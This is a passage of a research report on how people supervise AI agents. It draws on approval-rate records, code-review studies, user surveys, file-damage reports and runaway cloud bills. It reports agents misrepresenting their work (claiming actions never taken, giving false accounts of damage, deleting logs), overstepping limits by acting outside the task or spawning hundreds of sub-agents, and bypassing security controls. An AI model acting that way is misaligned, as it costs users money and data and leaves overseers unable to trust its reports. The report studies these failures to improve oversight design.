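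TaskVM offers some hope that a display can inform people without making them overconfident. Its users' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 26 for the chat window. The most likely reason for the contrast with the Magentic-UI result is that the green ticks reflected the agent's own assessment, whereas TaskVM's display drew on what the apps showed. However, the comparison with the chat window rests on about 20 answers per display, and the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance.

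*Looks Fine to Me* found that people who often missed hidden faults in an agent's code readily spotted work that failed visibly. In interviews beforehand, people described similar experiences with AI in everyday use. One had been accepting an AI's output until it cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

This suggests that a dashboard for someone like Joan should focus less on describing what the agent did and more on showing its failures. For the hotel, software would open the booking page, compare the beds, dates and cancellation terms with her request, and show her only the mismatches and the agent's guesses. She would still have to decide whether they matter. She could open the full trace if one of them looked odd, but she wouldn't need to read it to learn that the room has one bed.

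## Usage records from deployed agents

The people in the usability studies knew they were supposed to check the agent. Companies that run agents record what people do when nobody has asked them to check and a mistake would damage their own work. Most published records come from coding agents, so they mainly describe developers.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It gave a figure of 93% in its earlier account of how it built auto mode. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex but think about plans.

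The approval rate can't establish this on its own, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests. Five would do harm, and the user doesn't want another 25 for ordinary reasons, such as a slow test she would rather skip. Two very different users could leave the same record:

| | Reads every request | Refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | 97% |
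| Harmful requests refused (of 5) | 5 | 0.15 on average |

Real agents may make even fewer dangerous requests than that 3%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to rate nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and the model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Someone who refused exactly those actions would still approve 99.2%, so a high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. The trial with the planted dangerous command is better evidence because researchers knew which answer was right.

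A refusal doesn't prove that the user prevented anything. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The same study warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future. A dashboard would make that mistake if it stopped asking a user about calendar changes after ten approvals.

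A user who rejects a plan may only want to revise it. Joan might send back a sensible plan because it has her flying on Friday and she can't leave until Saturday. Developers often object to what agents produce. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, so a 39% rejection rate for plans looks like ordinary conversation.

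The high rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, perhaps because a plan makes a misunderstanding visible. But in the trial of everyday tasks, few participants distrusted the flawed plans, so a high rate doesn't guarantee that people reject the right plans.

### Standing permissions

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that runs Python", which are nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had one that allows practically any command.

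Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched prompts off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. Standing rules, like Firefox's saved decisions about browser warnings, should lower that rate, but Anthropic's figure rose from 93% to 97%. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have made fewer bad requests, or the company may have counted differently.

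Developers have a strong reason to write such rules because, according to Anthropic, they face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Joan sees only a handful of prompts, so she has less reason to turn them off, but she still pressed "always allow".

### What changes with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined how people's use of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

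One reading is that people come to trust the agent, and that trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, in which they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

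The rise in interruptions is the main support for this second reading, but part of the rise is probably mechanical. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next request, while a user who has turned prompts off has to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day and may have worked this way from the start.

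Users appear to interrupt agents more to steer them than to stop something dangerous. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a harmful action wasn't among the five common reasons listed.

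In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, which partly tests whether people who delegate more compensate by supervising better. They found that developers who gave agents more autonomy neither approved actions more carefully nor used more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, these developers more often approved actions without close review, and autonomy was unrelated to the use of safeguards in all 110 comparisons. Careful code review didn't carry over to actions either. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Still, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent and intervened when needed, which may make up for careless approval, but a survey can't show whether it does.

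Independent records are less encouraging. In Baumann and colleagues' collection, the share of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Interruptions in Claude Code stayed at roughly 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Developers as a group handed over far more work without interrupting more often, though these figures show change over calendar time, not how each developer changed with experience.

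Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it themselves. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 committed lines in the agent-written sessions, compared with 0.12 in the human-written ones. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent objections don't guarantee that people object to the most important faults.

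I therefore expect experienced users to be better at keeping an agent on course, but I don't assume they are better at preventing harm. Even the advantage in steering may not apply to Joan. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, while her agent works all afternoon. By the time she looks, it may already have bought something, and interrupting it might only prevent the next purchase.

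### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes under manual approval and auto mode, its automatic reviewer. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the harm done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database.

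Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. Then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, even though the two modes were equally safe. The system might flag more auto-mode sessions because they run longer, or because a blocked attempt looks suspicious in itself.

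Users also chose their own mode, so the manual group includes the riskiest work of anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally. In manual sessions, broad standing rules let commands through without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets the broadest rules aside. Some of the harm under "manual approval" may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw beforehand. The comparison is fair to how people use prompts in practice, but it is a poor measure of what happens when they read them.

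Anthropic doesn't say whether the model that graded the sessions could tell which mode each had used, or whether people checked its scores. It also doesn't give the number of sessions, which matters because a gap of this size could be chance with 200 in each group but almost certainly not with 2,000.

The planted-command trial found an effect in the same direction, so auto mode probably reduces serious harm among users like these, though by an unknown amount. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it could have measured the reduction by switching a random half of accounts first and counting harm across all sessions in both halves.

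### Do reviewers of agents' code stop looking?

When a coding agent proposes a change to an open-source project, a developer usually reads it before it goes in. The developer can approve it, request changes or comment without a verdict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals. Together, these reviewers made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

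| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late half shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, because reviewers approved more while commenting 22% less. But the agents' code may instead have improved, since the companies updated their agents that year, and better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but that would happen under either explanation.

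Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. In January, they approved 30.7% of agents' proposals and 37.8% of people's proposals to the same projects. By June, approval of people's proposals had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents. The gap was wider in July, but that month's human figure is based on only 207 reviews. Habituation and better agent code could each explain this change, because either would raise approvals for agents alone.

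The most direct test separated the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. If agents improved, approvals should rise with the date, whereas habituation should make them rise with the number of reviews someone has done. Yu and colleagues estimated both effects for each of 343 reviewers. Approvals rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for only 46%.

That weakly favours habituation. A reviewer's later reviews also have later dates, and the median reviewer in the study had done only 17, so the effect of having done more reviews is very hard to separate from the effect of the date. The code could also improve with experience, since a developer who has used an agent for months may have learned to give it clearer instructions.

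The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This probably reflects a growing backlog, since a proposal can wait all day for a review that takes one minute. A backlog could make people careless even without habituation.

Other records offer some support for the improvement theory. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that problems became less frequent over time. But they counted only problems that developers visibly objected to, so the count would also fall if developers stopped checking the agents' work. A growing share of the problems were agents' inaccurate reports about their own work, which a hurried reviewer who trusts the agent's summary would be especially likely to miss.

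The code-review study therefore shows that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but not that they missed more problems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. A good measure would be how often approved changes later needed fixing. If changes approved late in the study needed fixing no more often than those approved early, the reviewers were right to relax.

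### Records from consumer agents

No company appears to have published how often people approve or refuse a consumer agent's requests. The closest records come from Perplexity Computer, a general-purpose agent that can browse, create documents and use connected apps. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) examined 10,000 sessions from February to May 2026. Three of its four authors work for Perplexity, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

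Approval prompts appeared in 24.2% of the sessions and open clarifying questions in 16.9%. Users stopped the agent in 3.7% of sessions. Sessions averaged 5.3 requests, so users stopped the agent in roughly 0.7% of turns, assuming few did so more than once per session. Even new Claude Code users interrupted in 5% of turns.

The study suggests that users largely trusted the agent to finish. They may also have stopped watching, because the agent averaged 26 minutes of work per session. Either way, they don't seem to have watched and interrupted the agent as developers do. The comparison is rough, since the two companies may define a stop differently and many of Computer's users were doing office work, not errands.

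Other records show that agents are reaching people more like Joan, but not how well those people supervise them. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) found that 55% of requests to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser were for personal use, including shopping and travel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of OpenAI's Codex is growing fastest among people who aren't developers. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, so they have to divide their attention among them.

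Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. When a session ran into trouble, apparent novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This suggests that a warning may do little to help a novice who can't tell what to do next.

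Occupation mattered much less than knowledge of the task. People outside software jobs had a confirmed success in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software. Joan can't program, but she knows how to book a holiday, so calling her a "nonexpert" may understate how well she can direct a travel-booking agent.

So we don't know whether people like her approve nearly everything, whether real payments make them more careful, or how soon they turn prompts off. Meta and OpenAI could find out from their own records, preferably by linking each approval to what happened next. A purchase approved within a second and canceled the next morning is much better evidence of inattention than a 97% approval rate.

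## What users report in posts, surveys and interviews

Posts, surveys and interviews can help explain what usage records can't, such as why someone pressed "allow" or what they thought the agent was doing. Most people who have posted or responded so far are experienced and technical, and their accounts leave out any failures they didn't notice.

### What people complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They excluded service outages and complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. In a check against human readers, about 95% of its flags were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures the readers found.

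The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories and seven groups, a scheme they call MANDATE after the groups' initials.

| Group | Share of failures | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%) |
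| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Acting on work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The only category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The only category |

The largest of the 23 failure categories was agents that kept running without making progress. One user described an agent stuck in a loop that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Another 9.1% of failures involved excessive use of resources, as when an agent called a language model separately for each of 50 items that a simple lookup could have handled. Together, these two problems made up almost a quarter of the failures.

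Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7%. The termination and resource group grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, or about ten points in all. Part of that growth follows from the fall in adherence failures, because the shares must add up to 100%. If the group had started at 25% and only adherence failures had become rarer, it would have reached about 29%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people now give agents larger jobs, which leave more room for waste. Measurements of token use support this, since an agent's token use grows faster than the length of its job.

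Complaints about cost also stand out among users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 posts about it, including some by people who couldn't program. A language model judged whether each post described the fulfilment of something the writer valued. It judged that 54.6% of all posts did, but only 35.3% of those about what a run consumed and cost, the lowest rate for any of the 18 parts of the agent they examined.

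These users objected to spending they couldn't see, but seldom to the price itself. One was paying for an automatic check every half hour, 48 a day, to find out whether anything was scheduled. Another had set an alert at 40,000 tokens, yet single messages still used more than 100,000, even when the message was only "test".

### What people remember and what they expect to notice

Posts are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 heavy users of agents, first asking them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific case that counted as a failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. For every category, at least one participant reported a similar experience. For example, 13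 of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered users or apologized too much said they had met one, although nobody had mentioned this unprompted.

Neither the number of people who recalled a failure nor the number of Reddit reports about it predicted how many people recognised it from a scenario (rank correlations of −0.06 and 0.03). A company that asks users an open question about problems will therefore get a short and misleading list.

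Eleven of the 17 people who rated the stalled-agent scenario had experienced it. With so few raters, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 83%. They were asked whether it had ever happened to them, so their answers are weak evidence of the risk on any one errand. Researchers have barely studied this failure. Mittal and colleagues found only three papers on preventing it, none about agents working for a user, and no agreed name for it.

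Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious categories as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work that was never done were all rated as both serious and hard to notice.

This noticeability score is an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. To get a detection rate, the researchers would have had to plant failures and count how many of them people caught. Someone who has missed a failure every time it occurred will say she has never experienced it and then guess how noticeable it is. The correlation may also partly reflect how people think about severity, because a hidden failure sounds worse than an obvious one.

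People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only found it plausible, and they were more willing to keep delegating. Perhaps they had learned that they could cope. But the respondents were current heavy users, so the survey left out anyone who had given up on agents after a serious failure.

### What developers watch for, and when they stop

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They put most of their effort into setting limits and drafting a plan with the agent before a run, and reviewing the result afterwards.

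The length of a run often caught their attention. One developer said that after thirty minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing "Things I didn't even ask." Joan could use the same cue if her dashboard showed that a hotel search normally takes ten minutes and this one had taken forty. But noticing a problem didn't always help these developers, because an agent that had gone off course was hard to redirect. One preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

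They took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it, although 11.5% of the failures in Mittal and colleagues' collection were departures from an expected or approved course. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. They also tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, so they checked least where they were least able to spot mistakes. Joan may do the same with the terms of a travel insurance policy.

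These interviews offer little guidance on cost meters because the developers had generous token allowances, and cost hardly affected how they supervised agents. They also gave agents fairly small jobs, which needed less supervision than an afternoon of making bookings would.

*Let the Agent Do It?* covers approval prompts in more detail, drawing on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

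| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
| I look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |

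People probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. In Anthropic's trial, which involved different people in an artificial setting, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Users were more forthcoming about when their attention lapses. They said it drops as requests become familiar, after an agent has done well several times, and when a deadline is close. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another thought that following the agent's reasoning too closely would turn a user into a maintainer.

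Posts by OpenClaw users suggest that people mind answering prompts more than having something to look at. Some users complained that the agent asked again about steps they had already authorized. One user, whose approval dialogs never appeared, had to keep a browser window open and authorize each step by hand. But users didn't object to every checkpoint. One was content with a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". Of the posts about approvals and other points of human control, 67.7% described a fulfilled value, well above the average. The rate was only 29.4% among posts where the main consequence the user described was the work of supervising.

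### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports, mostly from developers, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In an example from the paper, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt contains a long script full of checks and symbols, along with an option never to ask again about the editing command inside it. If the user accepts that option, she allows later edits that she hasn't seen.

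In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and at least six of those reports also involved an uninformative prompt. This doesn't establish that automatic approval is more dangerous than an uninformative prompt, because nobody knows how many people used automatic approval or how many saw uninformative prompts.

The agents often gave no sign that anything was wrong. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the damage, the agent carried on as normal in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that the user couldn't fully recover from.

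Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, another 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. These figures don't show how often people catch such damage in general, because someone who doesn't know that a file is missing has no reason to report it. The 8% are on record only because security researchers described those cases.

### What people want to see

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, 56.1% wanted finer control over what it may do or use, and slightly under half wanted to see what it had accessed. Yet 42.1% sometimes skip the reasoning already on their screens. The most likely explanation is that people want a record they can search after something goes wrong, and have little interest in reading commentary while the agent works.

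The record of an agent's steps can matter even when the result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests agents on its own kind of work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The scientists found the shortcut only by going back over the agent's steps. A dashboard that checks only results would have the same weakness, because Joan's hotel could meet every requirement she listed even if the agent had looked at just one booking site.

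But few people will read everything that agents write. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh, who cite this example, argue for showing a few cues that reveal a problem while someone can still act on it. The laboratory's lead researcher used one such cue, a plot of a fly's two front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the plot don't alternate, the analysis has gone wrong. Anybody who knows how flies walk can check this in seconds.

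Even with this cue, people can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The people in this laboratory were also experts whose job was to find fault with agents. For Joan, a comparable cue might be the flight and hotel dates shown side by side. She could then spot a booking for the wrong weekend, but not a nonrefundable rate.

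The researchers who collected the file-damage reports built a system that shows users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen a list of the files it added, altered or deleted. For Joan's calendar, the list would include "Dentist, moved to mid-April", with a button to reject the change. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so the system asks for permission first.

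Users' own remedies are often weaker. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, the most common long-term response to a failure was to change the instructions (36% of proposed remedies), even though ignored instructions were the second-largest category in the Reddit posts. One participant went further and set limits on time and the number of attempts, which would at least end a stalled run if software enforced them.

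### Failures and people missing from these accounts

Waste may top the MANDATE list partly because a stuck agent or a used-up allowance is hard to overlook. Suppose agents stall 100 times and move an appointment without permission 100 times. If people notice 90 of the stalls but only 20 of the moved appointments, and report one in ten of the failures they notice in a post, nine posts will describe stalls and two will describe moved appointments. Stalling will look more than four times as common, although the two failures happened equally often.

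Ratings at the end of a job can also miss failures. Joan might give her trip five stars before she finds out about the dentist. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using OpenClaw, describes "delegation regret", in which someone is satisfied with the result but unhappy that the agent took an unauthorized action to get it.

Researchers could find some of these failures by showing users a list of everything their agent did last week and asking which actions they knew about and which they would have refused. The list would also help users remember, as the scenarios did in Mittal and colleagues' survey.

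People like Joan are mostly absent from these samples. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit forums about writing and administrative work, but the ones they found were nearly inactive and had fewer than 100 members. In their survey, 77% of participants worked in software engineering or research, and only 8% were 45 or older. The Reddit posts also predate Muse and Dots.

### Surveys of nonexperts

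Several surveys have reached a broader public, but they mostly covered what people would want from an agent, and few respondents probably had much experience supervising one. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) gave 289 American adults who had used AI a set of everyday scenarios. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. Many were happy for an agent to do much of a task as long as they stayed involved or made the final decision. The study didn't test whether they would notice a signal that they needed to make a decision.

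People's answers about letting AI spend money depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a Visa survey reported in Chain Store Age's *Visa*, six in ten US consumers would not let AI spend any amount without approval. In a Croud survey described in ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026), 69% would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual purchase. If both samples represent the same public, at least 29% of people would give both answers. Some may be thinking of small purchases, such as washing powder, when they answer one question and of their savings when they answer the other.

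Even people who like the idea of shopping agents disagree about how much one should be allowed to spend. Among Americans who expected to use one, YouGov found that 26% of women and 14% of men preferred a limit below $25, while 12% of women and 25% of men would allow purchases over $100. No single default would suit them all, and most of their limits would be too low for Joan's flights.

Asking nonexperts whether they understand the risks is unlikely to reveal what they are missing. A survey of 5,154 American adults, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, suggests that using AI raises people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports a similar problem among ten people with no technical background, only one of whom had tried an agent. After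 working through a guided security check of OpenClaw, participants said they had previously thought they understood the risks of AI assistants fairly well.

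## Runaway bills, spending alerts and hard limits

People who don't know what can go wrong with an agent won't think to limit it, so they depend on the limits their provider sets. In 2026, several agents ran up large bills because nobody had set a limit, or because the apparent limit only sent an alert. Most of those who had to pay were technical people or companies, but the settings involved aren't unique to programming.

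### Four bills

On 9 May an agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Its owner wanted an index of the network and had given the agent access to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power (Lan Tian, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, 2026). InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five large machines and then repeated the setup several times. Members of the network thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30.

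The agent had mentioned the cost to the wrong people. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) quotes it telling the network's volunteers that its machines were "consuming credits with each passing hour". The volunteers had no reason to save its owner money and set out to waste more of it. After stopping the agent, the owner planned to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key, which is a sensible fix. The only evidence for the size of the bill is an email in which the owner asked the volunteers for donations. The owner later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

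The largest of the four figures is the least certain. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, describes someone who asked a test version of OpenAI's Codex to check the design of one part of a program. Codex started 826 sub-agents, switched to a more capable model and moved on to login systems, audits and release work. None of these steps required the user's confirmation. Cross gives an estimated cost of $78,000 but shows no invoice, and the agent had deleted most of its logs.

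One group of 104 sub-agents recorded about 148 billion tokens. At the GPT-5 input prices used earlier for the 100-round job, these tokens would cost about $18,000 if the provider had cached all of them and $185,000 if it had cached none. The token count is therefore consistent with a bill of $78,000, but also with a much smaller or larger one.

A financial company's accounting agent lost money faster than either of these. Mandiant, Google's security firm, describes the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) summarises it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent was looking for discrepancies in the company's accounts when it came to a damaged entry. The tool it used to format the entry failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

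That is about $3.30 a request and at least $830 a minute. An $800 alert would have gone off within the first minute. An employee who took ten minutes to respond, the average for nurses in the filmed hospital wards, would have stopped the agent at about $9,100. Churchill instead recommends checking a limit before every paid action. A limit of 200 requests would have ended the loop at about $670.

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of a software company, had prepaid for tokens to run a coding agent and set the balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. He glanced at his usage dashboard at dinner and saw that his weekend's coding had cost $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). Jenkins blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of chatting with it and asking for more.

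A prepaid balance is normally a hard cap, since work stops when the money runs out. With automatic refilling, the balance only shows how much money is left and no longer limits spending. Jenkins could have had a checkpoint at no extra cost by leaving that setting off, because he would have had to decide whether to spend another $1,000 when the balance ran out.

| Case | Signal while money was being spent | Who could have seen it | What would probably have limited the loss |
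|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | The agent's public messages, and AWS's record of new machines | The volunteers; the owner, if he or she had looked | A limit on the size and number of machines |
| Codex run | A growing number of sub-agents | The user, if the app displayed them | A limit on sub-agents, or a checkpoint before adding more |
| Accounting agent | The same request failing repeatedly | Software counting requests; hardly any person in time | A cap on requests |
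| Self-refilling wallet | A usage dashboard and card charges | Jenkins | No automatic refill |

The last column is a judgment, because nobody reran these jobs with the limits in place. Case reports also can't show how often such bills occur, since people who stop an agent after it wastes $60, or whose cap worked, are unlikely to make the news. None of the four cases clearly involves a nonexpert. But they do show that an agent can spend money faster than a person would plausibly notice, so an email alert is not enough on its own.

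### Limits that didn't stop the spending

Setting a spending limit doesn't always prevent overspending. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer describes running ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT plan in July. One session used up its allowance, then continued through a separately billed service it could reach, spending about $453 in a day. The developer had set a monthly limit of $600, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but the month ended at $812.47.

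The developer says that the limit behaved like a notification, but doesn't say that it malfunctioned. Automatic top-ups also charged the card three times, for a total of $329.25. A program that Codex had written made the paid requests, so they didn't appear in Codex's own log, and the developer discovered them on the billing dashboard. A user who reads only the agent's trace could miss spending in the same way.

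The developer had also assumed that Codex would ask before spending money, because Claude Code always had. Joan could make the same mistake if she moved from an agent that asks about every purchase to one that doesn't.

In the discussion below the post, another user suggested that Codex should ask before it starts using a paid service, and that approval should cover only a fixed amount for that task. The developer agreed, saying that people would soon click through a plain yes-or-no question. "I don't mind an agent spending money; I mind it deciding to", the developer wrote. This design combines a checkpoint with a hard cap, so if Joan approves $20 and then stops paying attention, she can lose at most $20.

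Delay is another reason why limits fail. AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ, and its budget alerts and automatic budget actions depend on those data. If an agent spends at a steady rate, the final bill is:

limit + (spending per hour × hours of delay)

The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour. With a 24-hour delay, a $50 limit could have let spending reach about $6,580, so it would not have helped on the day it was needed. However, AWS records the start of a new machine within minutes. At the same average rate, an owner who was told about the machines and shut them down within an hour would have lost less than $300.

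Software that has to stop an agent should therefore count something it can measure immediately, such as requests, tokens or machines. It can also reserve the most an action could cost before allowing it to run. If the next action could cost up to $5 and only $3 of the limit remains, the software blocks it without waiting for a bill.

Attacks using stolen or exposed keys have revealed the same weakness. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys. In a case reported by the technology journalist Morales, a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap got a bill for $18,000 after an attacker used an exposed key. No agent caused either bill, but a runaway agent could also overspend before a slow limit takes effect.

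### The case for caps by default

*We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues that any service that charges by use should, by default, cut customers off at a set amount. Willison thinks a warning email is inadequate because it may arrive at midnight, and the customer can run up thousands of dollars in charges before morning. Customers who want no cap would tick a prominent box accepting responsibility for the charges.

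The usual objection to a cap is that it halts work people need, such as shutting down a business's website because a popular product has used up the month's budget. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no survey or trial as evidence, and the preference surely depends on the customer.

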